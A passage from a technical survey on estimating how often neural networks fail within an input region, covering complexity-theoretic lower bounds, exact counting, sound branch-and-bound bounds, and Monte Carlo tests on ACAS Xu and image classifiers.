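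Plain Monte Carlo achieves exponent ½, up to logarithmic factors, when it draws coordinates with a limited number of binary digits and evaluates the network exactly in integer arithmetic. The budget N counts every operation, including generating random bits, and the error bound holds with probability at least ⅔. Because this method is randomised, it should be compared with the corresponding lower bound for randomised algorithms, which assumes a randomised form of SETH.

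Earlier results had ruled out faster convergence for methods that only evaluate the network at chosen points. The new theorem also covers algorithms that read the weights.

The number of inputs doesn't have to grow. Feischl and colleagues give a version for any fixed number of inputs, even one, by storing many variables in a single coordinate. They use a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first η of the interval, stays at 1 in the middle, and falls back to 0 over the last η. A variable is false if the point lies in the first stretch and true if it lies in the last. The function expands either stretch to the whole interval, so the next layer can extract the next variable in the same way. Each assignment gets an interval of length ηⁿ, so the gap is the same as before. As in the earlier construction with one input, the depth grows with n, so depth alone can make the problem exponentially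 hard.

### Integrals and failure fractions

Lower bounds for integrals also apply to failure fractions, even though a failure fraction depends only on whether the output crosses a threshold, while an integral also depends on the output's size. This is because the integral of any output f between 0 and 1 equals the failure fraction of another classifier. That classifier takes an extra input u between 0 and 1 and is wrong when f(x) > u. For a fixed x, it is wrong for a fraction f(x) of the values of u, so its failure fraction p on the enlarged cube equals the integral of f.

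Fast methods for integrals don't carry over in the same way. With one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of ReLU units, so its integral is the weighted sum of their integrals. Feischl and colleagues give a formula for the integral of one unit over a round ball, which depends on the cut only through its distance from the centre. On a cube, they reduce the integral to a one-dimensional integral of a product of sin(v)/v factors, which standard numerical rules approximate quickly. Evaluating the product at one point takes time proportional to the number of inputs, but the error bound gets worse if a nonzero weight is close to 0. This is consistent with the #P-hardness of a single cut through a cube, which concerns exact volumes.

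The failure fraction can't be split up like this, because whether a weighted sum of units is positive depends on all of them. Soltanalian's hard networks also have one hidden layer, and if one of them fails on any input, the inputs it fails on have positive volume. Estimating p within any factor is therefore hard even for networks whose output is easy to integrate.

Integration is already hard for networks with two hidden layers. Feischl and colleagues construct such networks whose integral is either 0 or at least (η/k)ⁿ, where k is the maximum clause length. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, but the gap between them shrinks as k grows, so the argument doesn't give the exponent ½.

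Networks used in practice may be easier. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random points with fixed points that cover the cube more evenly. Feischl, Zehetgruber and Dick found that randomly initialised networks have properties that let this method converge faster than exponent ½. The method was unreliable on test functions modelled on the hard networks, which equal 1 near a random half of the cube's corners. It is not known whether some method provably converges faster than exponent ½ on a broad and useful class of networks.

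### After the refutation of SETH

Feischl and colleagues describe SETH as widely believed. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that refute it, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports. For any fixed clause length, they count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but under SETH it must approach n for long clauses. The algorithms also refute the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which deciding the satisfiability of formulas with three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0.

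The theorems on the exponent ½ are still correct as implications, but their assumption is false, so they no longer limit any algorithm. The new algorithms also show that reading the weights can beat sampling on the networks used in the proof. If a network encodes a formula with short clauses, an algorithm can recover the formula from the weights and decide whether the integral is zero in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, while sampling needs about 2ⁿ. In the sign construction, the count also gives p exactly.

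The saving may not matter at any realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that such a bound doesn't show whether the algorithm beats the best earlier one at any size anyone could write down.

The new algorithms work on formulas, so they don't provide a faster way to integrate every ReLU network. The proof by Feischl and colleagues also works under a different assumption, because their gap holds for clauses of any length. Cygan and colleagues proposed that if clauses can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm decides satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses, for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that this hypothesis remains open. An integration algorithm with γ = 0.6 and a running time of N times a polynomial in the size of the network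 would refute it, because applying the algorithm to networks for formulas with long clauses would decide satisfiability in about 2^(0.84n) steps times a polynomial.

This is weaker support than SETH seemed to offer. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the new method to constraints that each involve up to n^(9/10) variables, if the number of constraints is at most proportional to n. The remaining hope for the hypothesis lies mainly with formulas with many more clauses than variables. Other assumptions about exact running times failed in the same month. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) mentions algorithms from an Anthropic model that beat the long-standing records for two standard problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths.

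Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that deciding whether a formula of length L is satisfiable takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps in the worst case, for every fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis, since √log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

Under this hypothesis, relative approximation of p still takes nearly exponential time. The sign construction turns a formula of length L into a network whose size s is proportional to L, up to logarithmic factors. A deterministic algorithm that estimated p within a factor of a million in 2^(s^0.99) steps would therefore refute the hypothesis. A randomised version of the hypothesis gives the same result for randomised algorithms. These hypotheses rule out dramatic improvements on sampling, but they allow an improvement from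 2ⁿ to 2^(n/10).

### P ≠ NP and VP ≠ VNP

The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results don't depend on SETH or ETH. NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. #P-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm computes the exact answer unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Neither possibility has been ruled out as of December 2026. Solving all of #P in polynomial time would also give P = NP, so it is safer to assume that #P has no such algorithms than to assume that P ≠ NP.

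In November 2026, AI models proved a related statement about counting, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns arithmetic circuits, which start from numbers or variables and only add and multiply. VP contains the families of polynomials that small arithmetic circuits can compute, and VNP is a larger class that corresponds to #P. The central example is the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign replaced by a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

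Gaussian elimination computes determinants quickly, but no comparably fast method is known for permanents. If a matrix's entries are all 0 or 1, its permanent counts the ways to pair every row with a different column so that each chosen entry is 1. Valiant proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete. He also conjectured that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published independent proofs of this conjecture on 23 November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean.

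If VP ≠ VNP, no short sequence of additions and multiplications solves this #P-complete problem by computing the permanent as a polynomial. An ordinary algorithm can also inspect the binary digits of a number, branch on what it finds, and use the fact that every entry is 0 or 1. For example, the permanent and the determinant of a whole-number matrix differ by an even number, because changing the sign of a term changes the total by twice that term. A computer can therefore find the last binary digit of the permanent quickly by computing the determinant. VP ≠ VNP doesn't rule out a fast method that finds all the digits.

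Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP and VNP were equal, small Boolean circuits could solve every #P problem, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proofs that VP and VNP differ rule out that route to fast counting, but not others. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper on P versus NP and VP versus VNP: "we resolve the latter problem, but not the former". According to Root.cz, Aaronson responded that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

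### Additive error without random numbers

For additive error, plain Monte Carlo already runs in polynomial time, so reading the weights could only reduce the time or remove the need for randomness. A deterministic algorithm that always estimated p within 0.01 would be valuable because it would give sound bounds on p, whereas sampling gives bounds that hold only at some confidence level.

Whether such an algorithm can run in polynomial time is another form of a central question in complexity theory, which is whether efficient algorithms ever need randomness. Consider a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least ⅔. For a fixed input, its answer depends only on its coin tosses, and a Boolean circuit of polynomial size computes the answer from them. The sign construction also works for circuits, with a maximum for "or", a minimum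 for "and" and a minus sign for "not", and it produces a network whose failure fraction p is exactly the probability of a "yes". An estimate of p within 0.01 shows whether this probability is at least ⅔ or at most ⅓, which gives the correct answer. A deterministic polynomial-time estimator would therefore provide a deterministic polynomial-time replacement for every such randomised algorithm.

Conversely, if every polynomial-time randomised test that works outside a narrow gap had a deterministic replacement, so would the sampling test that separates p ≤ c from p ≥ c + 0.01. One could then estimate p by running that replacement for different values of c.

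Most theorists expect that randomness is unnecessary. One reason is that a single list of points can serve for every network of a given size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random list of about 3.5 billion points has a positive chance of giving an estimate within 0.01 for every network that can be described in a million bits, all at once. Such a list must therefore exist, and it would work without reading the weights, but the argument doesn't show how to find it.

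Impagliazzo and Wigderson's 1997 construction could give a deterministic algorithm for estimating p, the share of the ball that the network gets wrong. They assume that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) requires Boolean circuits of exponential size. From such a problem, they build a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no circuit of a given polynomial size can distinguish from truly random bits. Because the seed is so short, there are only polynomially many seeds, and a deterministic algorithm can try them all, use each resulting string to choose a point in the ball, and report the share of points that the network gets wrong. This share must be close to p, because otherwise the network could be used to distinguish the strings from random bits.

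Nobody has proved the assumption about circuits. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't prove it, because they concern arithmetic circuits, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* describes lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques. In practice, plain Monte Carlo is usually run with an ordinary software pseudorandom generator. This works well, but no theorem guarantees that it will for every network.

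## Experiments with exact counts and bounds on small networks

For a network with only a few inputs, a computer can find the exact failure fraction, or guaranteed bounds on it, even though computing it is #P-hard in general. Experiments show how soon this stops working as the number of inputs grows, and they provide exact values for checking faster methods.

### Exact counting by repeated splitting

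The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues relies on a verifier, a program that decides whether a box of inputs contains any point with a given property. For each box, the counter asks the verifier up to two questions:

1. Does the box contain a failure? If not, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Does the box contain a point where the network is right? If not, every point in the box is a failure, and the counter adds the whole box.

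If both answers are yes, the box is mixed, so the counter cuts it in half and repeats the questions for each half. At the end, p is the total size of the all-failing boxes divided by the size of the original box. For the small network with two inputs and 10,201 grid points, this procedure finds the 8,951 violations. Any verifier works if its answers are always correct. A verifier that sometimes fails to rule out a violation makes the count too high.

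Marzari and colleagues remark that the method doesn't need a grid if the verifier can handle continuous inputs. But without a grid the splitting may never end, because if the failure region has a slanted edge, some box always straddles it, however small the boxes get. On a grid, the splitting ends at the latest when each box holds a single point.

The counter was tested on randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. It took 196, 210 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs. On three networks with five inputs and one with ten, it had no answer after 24 hours.

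The jump comes from the number of mixed boxes. The main experiments used a grid step of 0.001, so each input has 1,001 possible values. A boundary that crosses a two-dimensional grid passes through about a thousand cells. In five dimensions, a similar boundary passes through about 1,000⁴ cells, or a trillion, and the counter may have to separate the points on either side of it almost one at a time.

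Splitting doesn't save time in two dimensions either. A grid with two inputs and a step of 0.001 has about a million points, and running one of these networks on all of them takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in about a second. If the exact counter used the same grid, checking every point would have been thousands of times faster than splitting.

### Random halving

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose CountingProVe, which adapts a 2007 method for #SAT. It counts the failures exactly in one small, randomly chosen part of the box and scales up the result. One run works as follows:

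1. Draw random points from the current box and keep the ones that fail.
2. Choose an input, taking each in turn, and cut the box at the median value of that input among the failures. About half of the failures then lie on each side.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the failures in the remaining box exactly. Multiply their share of the original box by 2ˢ, to make up for the discarded sides, and then by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety margin.

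The program does t runs and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on p.

The proof that this bound is usually correct holds wherever the cuts fall. A failing point survives each cut with probability ½, because the coin flip is independent of the cut's position. It therefore survives all s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ. Multiplying by 2ˢ makes the average result of a run equal to p, and the safety margin lowers that average to 2^(−β)p. By Markov's inequality, a run exceeds p with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported bound is too high only if all t runs exceed p, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

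The experiments use β = 0.02 and t = 350 runs. The result of a single run can exceed p with probability as high as 98.6%. But because βt = 7, the smallest of the 350 results is a correct lower bound on p with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99.2%.

For an upper bound, the program applies the same method to the points where the network is right and subtracts the result from 1. The paper gives the interval between the two bounds the same 99% confidence as each bound, but the proof supports only 98.4% because either bound can be wrong.

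| Inputs | Exact p | CountingProVe interval | Time for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| 2 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 2 | 68.05% | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 minutes |
| 5 | no answer in 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| 5 | no answer in 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| 5 | no answer in 24 hours | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 minutes |
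| 10 | no answer in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |

Marzari and colleagues also tested ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that many verification papers use as a benchmark. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Under one safety rule, the output for "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is far away and much slower. In these networks, the highest score marks the least recommended advice. The rule defines a box of inputs instead of a ball around an example, but the counting problem is the same.

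For 34 networks that break this rule, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals averaging 2.83 percentage points wide. For the network numbered 2.7, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%. For two others, the lower bound was 0, so the interval didn't show that any failure exists.

### Polynomial time and loose bounds

Marzari and colleagues argue that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time if every cut shrinks the problem by at least a fixed fraction. After a number of cuts proportional to the logarithm of the original size, the remaining problem has constant size, so even an exponential-time counter can handle it.

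This argument depends on what "size" means. If it means the length of the network's description, cutting the box doesn't reduce it, because the cuts don't remove any inputs or units. If it means the number of grid points, as in the rule for choosing s, the cuts do reduce it, but a running time polynomial in that number is no improvement on checking every point.

A different argument can still support the claim. If each of n inputs has K possible values, about n log₂ K halvings leave a single grid point, and one run of the network shows whether that point fails. For five inputs with 1,001 values each, this takes about 50 cuts. The argument also holds for uneven cuts. If a cut divides the points into shares a and 1 − a, and the fair coin decides which share to keep, the expected change in the base-2 logarithm of the number of points is the average of log₂ a and log₂(1 − a). That average is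 at most −1, so each cut lowers the logarithm by at least 1 on average.

The method can therefore be fast, but it guarantees only that the lower bound is rarely too high. An algorithm that always returned 0 would meet this guarantee too. For the earlier network with 50 inputs and p = 2⁻⁵⁰, the random draws will almost certainly contain no failures, so the program has to cut the box without knowing where the failures are. Nearly every run ends in a box without failures and reports a bound of 0. No polynomial-time method can do much better for every network, because relative approximation is NP-hard.

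Bounds can also be loose when failures are common. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the network fails below 0.4. A cut at 0.2 leaves half of the failures on each side, so doubling the failing length on either side gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is exactly p. A cut at 0.3 gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on the left and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on the right. These two estimates still average 0.4, but the smallest of many runs will be 0.2, before the safety margin.

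Such errors multiply from cut to cut. If every cut divided the failures 60 to 40, each one would multiply the result by 1.2 or 0.8. After 17 cuts, as used for the two-input networks, the smallest of 350 runs would be less than 8% of p about nine times out of ten. The program therefore has to find the medians very precisely, so it draws 1.5 million points per cut, or 3 million for ACAS Xu. With 500,000 points per cut, the interval for the network with p = 55.22% widened from 3.4 to 13.8 percentage points.

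Even with perfect cuts, the safety margin also lowers the lower bound on the correct share by a factor of 2^(−0.02), or about 0.986. For a network with no failures, the upper bound on p is then about 1.4%. In the tests, five ACAS Xu networks that satisfy a second safety rule everywhere had upper bounds of 2.3% to 2.9%. Bringing the bound below 0.1% at the same confidence would require a β of about 0.0014, 4,850 runs and more precise cuts.

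A larger β saves time but gives a very wide interval. With β = 1.5 and only five runs, the network with p = 55.22% took 32 seconds, and the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%.

### Comparison with plain sampling

By Hoeffding's bound, about 26,500 random points are enough to estimate p within one percentage point at 99% confidence. One evaluation of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so the estimate takes well under a second on an ordinary computer. The resulting interval is two percentage points wide, narrower than the average CountingProVe interval after four hours. If none of the 26,500 points fails, p is below 0.02% at the same confidence.

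CountingProVe draws far more points than this. At 1.5 million points per cut, 17 cuts and 350 runs, one bound for a network with two inputs takes almost nine billion draws. The 1.5 million points drawn before the first cut come from the whole box, so the share of failures among them would estimate p to within 0.13 percentage points at 99% confidence, but the algorithm uses these failures only to place the cut.

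A slower method can be worth using if it provides something that plain sampling doesn't, such as bounds that hold with certainty, a small relative error when failures are too rare for random draws to find, or a complete list of the boxes where the network fails. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter produces such a list, which they suggest using to block unsafe actions while the system is running and to add the failing inputs to the training data. CountingProVe has none of these advantages, because it gives a statistical bound, discards most of the box in every run and depends on random draws to find the failures.

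### Sound bounds that tighten over time

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also split boxes, but they compute bounds on p rather than an exact count. Their program keeps one running total of the boxes it has proved to be all failing and another of the boxes it has proved to be all safe. The first total is a sound lower bound on p, and 1 minus the second is a sound upper bound. The undecided boxes make up the gap between the bounds, and the user can stop the program once the gap is small enough.

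To classify a box, the program computes limits on the network's output over the whole box. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each number in the network from the ranges of the numbers before it. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. These limits are always valid but can be far too wide. If two units both compute x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, which expresses each limit as a weighted sum of the inputs, so that repeated terms like these can cancel.

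Suppose that the box is the unit square and the network is wrong where x₁ + x₂ > 1, so that p = ½. Over the whole square the sum ranges from 0 to 2, which decides nothing, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Now cut the square into four equal squares:

- In the lower left square, the sum is at most 1, so the network is right everywhere.
- In the upper right square, the sum is at least 1, so the network is wrong everywhere except at one corner, which has no area.
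- In each of the other two squares, the sum ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so they remain undecided.

The bounds are now 0.25 and 0.75. Cutting each undecided square into four halves the gap between them again and doubles the number of undecided squares. After seven rounds in total, the gap is below 1%, and only 128 squares are undecided.

This works much worse in high dimensions. After seven rounds, the sides of the boxes are 1/128 as long as at the start. A boundary that depends on all n inputs then crosses on the order of 128ⁿ⁻¹ boxes, or about 10¹⁹ for ten inputs. Actual programs don't cut every input equally. The program by Boetius and colleagues processes the boxes with the most probability first and estimates which cut of each box will improve the limits most. This helps if only a few inputs matter in each part of the box, but not if the boundary depends on many inputs at once.

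The table compares their bounds with other results for the three ACAS Xu networks for which a later counter had found the exact p. That counter took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes per network.

| Network | Exact p | Sound bounds after 10 seconds | Sound bounds after 1 hour | CountingProVe after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.3% to 3.61% |
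| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.10% to 2.61% |
| 5.8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 1.96% to 4.65% |

All the intervals contain the exact values. After an hour, the sound bounds are much narrower than the statistical ones from CountingProVe, even though Boetius and colleagues used a ten-year-old processor and no graphics card. Plain sampling is still faster. For network 4.3, a sample of 26,500 points would typically give a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 1.25% to 1.63%, which is narrower than the sound bounds reached after an hour.

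Another ACAS Xu study examines how likely each of the five possible outputs is when each of 25 reference inputs changes slightly. Only two of the five input variables change, by up to 5% of their range, so these are two-dimensional problems. The program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that also gives sound results. SpaceScanner's time is its published figure, from a faster computer and different reference inputs.

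To find the limits of their program, Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark from US census data. A network with ten hidden units predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the program must prove or disprove that the network predicts this higher income about equally often for men and women. The easiest version has one input, the person's sex, and each later version adds one more, such as education or working hours. The program solved the versions with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes each, but didn't finish the eight-input version within the one-hour limit. With up to three inputs, checking every possible combination of input values was faster than using the program.

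With four inputs, the running time was almost the same for networks with 10 to 10,000 units in one layer and for networks with up to ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues found this unexpected and suggest that the larger networks didn't have more complicated boundaries because the task didn't require them. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can handle large networks with complicated boundaries.

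In another of their fairness tests, the program took 56 seconds to solve a problem for a network with two hidden units when the input distribution included impossible values, such as negative ages. When they restricted the distribution to realistic values, the program had no answer after 15 minutes. They attribute this to an intricate part of the decision boundary that had little probability under the first distribution but much more under the second.

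### Splitting on units instead of inputs

If the number of inputs is the main obstacle, a program can split on the network's ReLU units instead, as *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does. It makes one branch for inputs that give a unit a positive weighted sum, where the unit outputs that sum, and another for inputs that give it a negative one, where the unit outputs 0. Many units have the same sign for all the inputs in question and need no split. Once every unit has a fixed sign on a branch, the whole network is a single weighted sum there. The splitting therefore always ends, but N units can lead to as many as 2ᴺ branches.

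The drawback is that a branch of BaB-prob is a region with many slanted sides, and finding its probability is itself a hard volume problem. Boetius and colleagues mention this difficulty as the main obstacle to splitting on units. The probability of a box, by contrast, is often easy to compute, for instance by multiplying the lengths of its sides if the distribution is uniform.

BaB-prob's bounds are sound if its probabilities are exact, as its theory assumes. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random draws, so their results are statistical. They report a confidence above 99.99% for over 99.5% of the problems solved. Their formula for this confidence doesn't account for the program stopping as soon as its estimates appear decisive, so the true confidence may be lower.

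One experiment compares BaB-prob with the program of Boetius and colleagues on networks from a 2025 verification competition. The task is to decide, within 120 seconds, whether a network meets its specification with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems each program solved. For BaB-prob, it gives the result of the better of two versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on units |
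|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| ReluSplitter (MNIST digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on inputs does better on the two benchmarks with four or five inputs, and splitting on units does better from 30 inputs upwards. The number of units then limits which problems can be solved. On MNIST digits, which have 784 inputs, the better version of BaB-prob solved every problem for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It solved 93% with six such layers and 57% with ten.

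These tests are also mild. For the MNIST networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained themselves, the noise vector has a length of at most 0.02 in 99.7% of draws, and the network only has to avoid one randomly chosen wrong label. Larger noise would make more units change sign and give the program more branches to examine.

Plain sampling can answer the same question without branching. If one runs the network on 100,000 noisy inputs, the share that meets the specification is within 0.7 percentage points of the true probability at 99.99% confidence. This is enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below 95%, unless it is very close to 95%. When Wang and Tsiotras checked BaB-prob on very small networks, they took the result of a sampling tool as the correct answer. As long as BaB-prob estimates its own probabilities by sampling, it doesn't offer the certainty that would justify the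 extra work.

### Counting for binarised networks

An older approach avoids geometry by using binarised networks, which are already close to logical formulas. Their weights and the signals between units are all +1 or −1, and each unit outputs +1 if the number of incoming signals that match their weights reaches a cutoff. One can write this as a logical condition, and so turn the whole network and its safety rule into a formula. The hashing method for approximate counting can then estimate the number of failing inputs within a chosen relative error.

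Baluta, Shen and colleagues introduced this approach in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019). Unlike plain sampling, it can handle very rare failures, because a satisfiability solver searches for them. But every unit and connection lengthens the formula, which makes it harder to solve. The method also applies only to binarised networks. Marzari and colleagues point out that converting an ordinary network into a binarised one generally changes which inputs fail, so the count for the converted network doesn't apply to the original.

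### The case for certain bounds

Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk uses such as education, medicine, and self-driving cars and aircraft. A 99% interval is wrong in up to one run in a hundred, and the output doesn't show which one. A manufacturer could also repeat the sampling with different random numbers until the result looks good. With sound bounds, repetition can't produce a false result, and a regulator can check the proof for each box separately. Splitting can also prove that p is exactly 0, which no number of random draws can do.

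However, taking about four times as many draws reduces the risk of a wrong interval from 1% to one in a billion. At that lower risk, about 107,000 draws are enough to keep the error within one percentage point. A regulator can also prevent selective repetition by choosing the random numbers itself.

The proofs that the bounds are sound assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Boetius and colleagues note that a practical program must allow for these rounding errors, and that theirs doesn't yet do so. An error in the last digits could therefore, in principle, put a box on the wrong side of the boundary.

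For a controller with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a manufacturer can get a sampled estimate within a second and fairly tight sound bounds within an hour. For image classifiers, sound bounds are often infeasible to compute. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests, the program that splits on inputs solved none of the problems for several of the convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, even though it only had to decide whether a 95% threshold was met.

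## Experiments with plain sampling on larger networks

Plain Monte Carlo only requires running the network, so it works on networks far too large for exact counts or sound bounds. In 2021, Huang and colleagues tested image classifiers with up to 121 layers, using photographs with 150,528 input numbers. Later methods use samples to identify whole boxes of safe or unsafe inputs, or to certify a network across all its likely inputs rather than within one ball.

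### Radii with and without failures

Huang and colleagues ran their threshold test on MNIST digits, on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes) and on larger photographs from ImageNet. They measure the radius r in pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A second program looks for the largest radius at which the ball still passes by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii, which takes about 12 times as long as a single test. This search assumes that p never falls as the ball grows, which they acknowledge is unproved. For example, p would fall if the wrong labels filled only a thin shell near the centre, because they would make up a smaller share of a larger ball.

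Allowing a few failures makes the acceptable radius much larger. For a small CIFAR-10 network with 7,154 units, the verification program ERAN could usually prove that a ball contains no failure only for radii below 2. At a radius of 18.49, 70% of the balls passed the test for p below 0.001. ERAN uses approximations, so the true failure-free radii may be larger than those it proves. They can't be much larger for most popular networks, because earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite found that attacks succeed around almost every CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 8. Yet for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, more than 90% of the balls of radius 12.75 passed the test for p below 0.01.

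The two kinds of radius concern almost entirely different points. With 3,072 inputs, a cube of radius 2 fills about 10⁻²⁹⁶⁷ of the surrounding cube of radius 18.49, so random draws from the larger cube in practice never land in the smaller one.

The table gives average times for one test, in seconds, on a graphics processor.

| Network | Layers | Inputs | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
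|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 3,072 | 3.34 | 0.30 | 4.05 | 12.89 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 3,072 | 8.60 | 0.91 | 12.06 | 35.80 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 150,528 | 34.2 | 3.38 | 44.73 | 165.50 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 150,528 | 46.31 | 4.42 | 63.30 | 227.88 |

For the same number of draws, AlexNet takes about four times as long as DenseNet121, even though it has only eight layers, because each of its inputs contains 49 times as many numbers.

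ERAN took 2,971 seconds per ball on ResNet18, compared with 40 seconds for the sampling test at a limit of 0.0001. Huang and colleagues offer this comparison only for reference, but they describe the problems the two methods solve as very close when the limit is that small. The two problems can still have opposite answers, for instance if p is 0.000001.

### What the published tests support

The times in the table are lowest at a limit of 0.01 because the number of draws is lowest there. The 2021 formula gives only 85 draws at this limit because of the mistake described earlier, so a second rule sets the number instead. That rule requires at least 9(1 − ε)/ε draws for a limit ε, which is 891 here.

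The mistake also puts the cutoff too close to the limit, so networks exactly at the limit pass far too often. The table below shows this for all four limits. The last column is the upper Clopper-Pearson bound on p, at 99.9% confidence, for a network that only just passes.

| Limit | Draws | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with p at the limit | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 8 | 46% | p below 0.0024 |
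| 0.01 | 891 | 7 | 33% | p below 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 11,829 | 1,152 | 18% | p below 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 38,379 | 7,578 | 11% | p below 0.204 |

The intended chance in the fourth column is 0.1% in every row. The published passes are still evidence, but for weaker limits. The difference is small at 0.1 and 0.2.

The error probably changes the published radii only moderately, because p rises steeply once the radius exceeds a certain size. For ResNet18, the average radius is 59.47 at a limit of 0.01 and 68.53 at a limit of 0.1. Replacing 0.01 by 0.022 should therefore move the average by less than nine pixel values. One of the published averages for DenseNet121 must have another problem, because the average falls from 64.31 to 61.75 when the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and a looser limit can't reduce the largest acceptable radius around the same images.

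Comparisons between networks are also fairly reliable, since averaging over many images cancels much of the sampling noise. Huang and colleagues trained five similar MNIST networks, all with an accuracy between 98.4% and 99.1%, and measured their radii at a limit of 0.02 on 1,000 images. The radii revealed differences that accuracy alone would have hidden. Overtraining the network, removing its pooling layer or not normalising its inputs each made the average radius smaller. When 90% of the fives were missing from a network's training data, its radii were smallest around images of fives.

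They also tested balls around CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassifies. For RegNetX, 4.18% of these balls passed at a limit of 0.01 and a radius of 52.86, which means the network classifies almost all of the ball correctly even though it misclassifies the centre.

### The cost of a valid test

At a limit of 0.01, the corrected test uses about 11,000 draws and allows about 79 failures. At the measured speed, it takes 55 seconds per ball for ResNet50 instead of 4.42 seconds.

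At a limit of 0.001, the number of draws needed depends on which networks the test should accept. The published settings only require it to accept networks with p of at most one in a million. An exact binomial calculation shows that 9,230 draws are then enough if the test allows at most one failure, only slightly more than the original 8,991. But this test would reject a network with p = 0.0005 about 94% of the time. Accepting such networks reliably takes about 111,000 draws, or nine and a half minutes per ball for ResNet50.

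These figures apply to the 2021 version of the paper. Huang and colleagues published the work at ISSTA in 2022, and anyone who uses their program should check which formula it contains.

Recent work on related problems often avoids the normal approximation. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies under random noise, uses the Clopper-Pearson interval. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests networks after a compiler has optimised them, and needs a number of draws of the same order of magnitude as those above. In an experiment that disturbs nine pixels of an MNIST image, it takes 165,000 to 171,000 draws per image on average. Halving its margin multiplies the number of draws by 2.8.

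### ε-ProVe: testing boxes with samples

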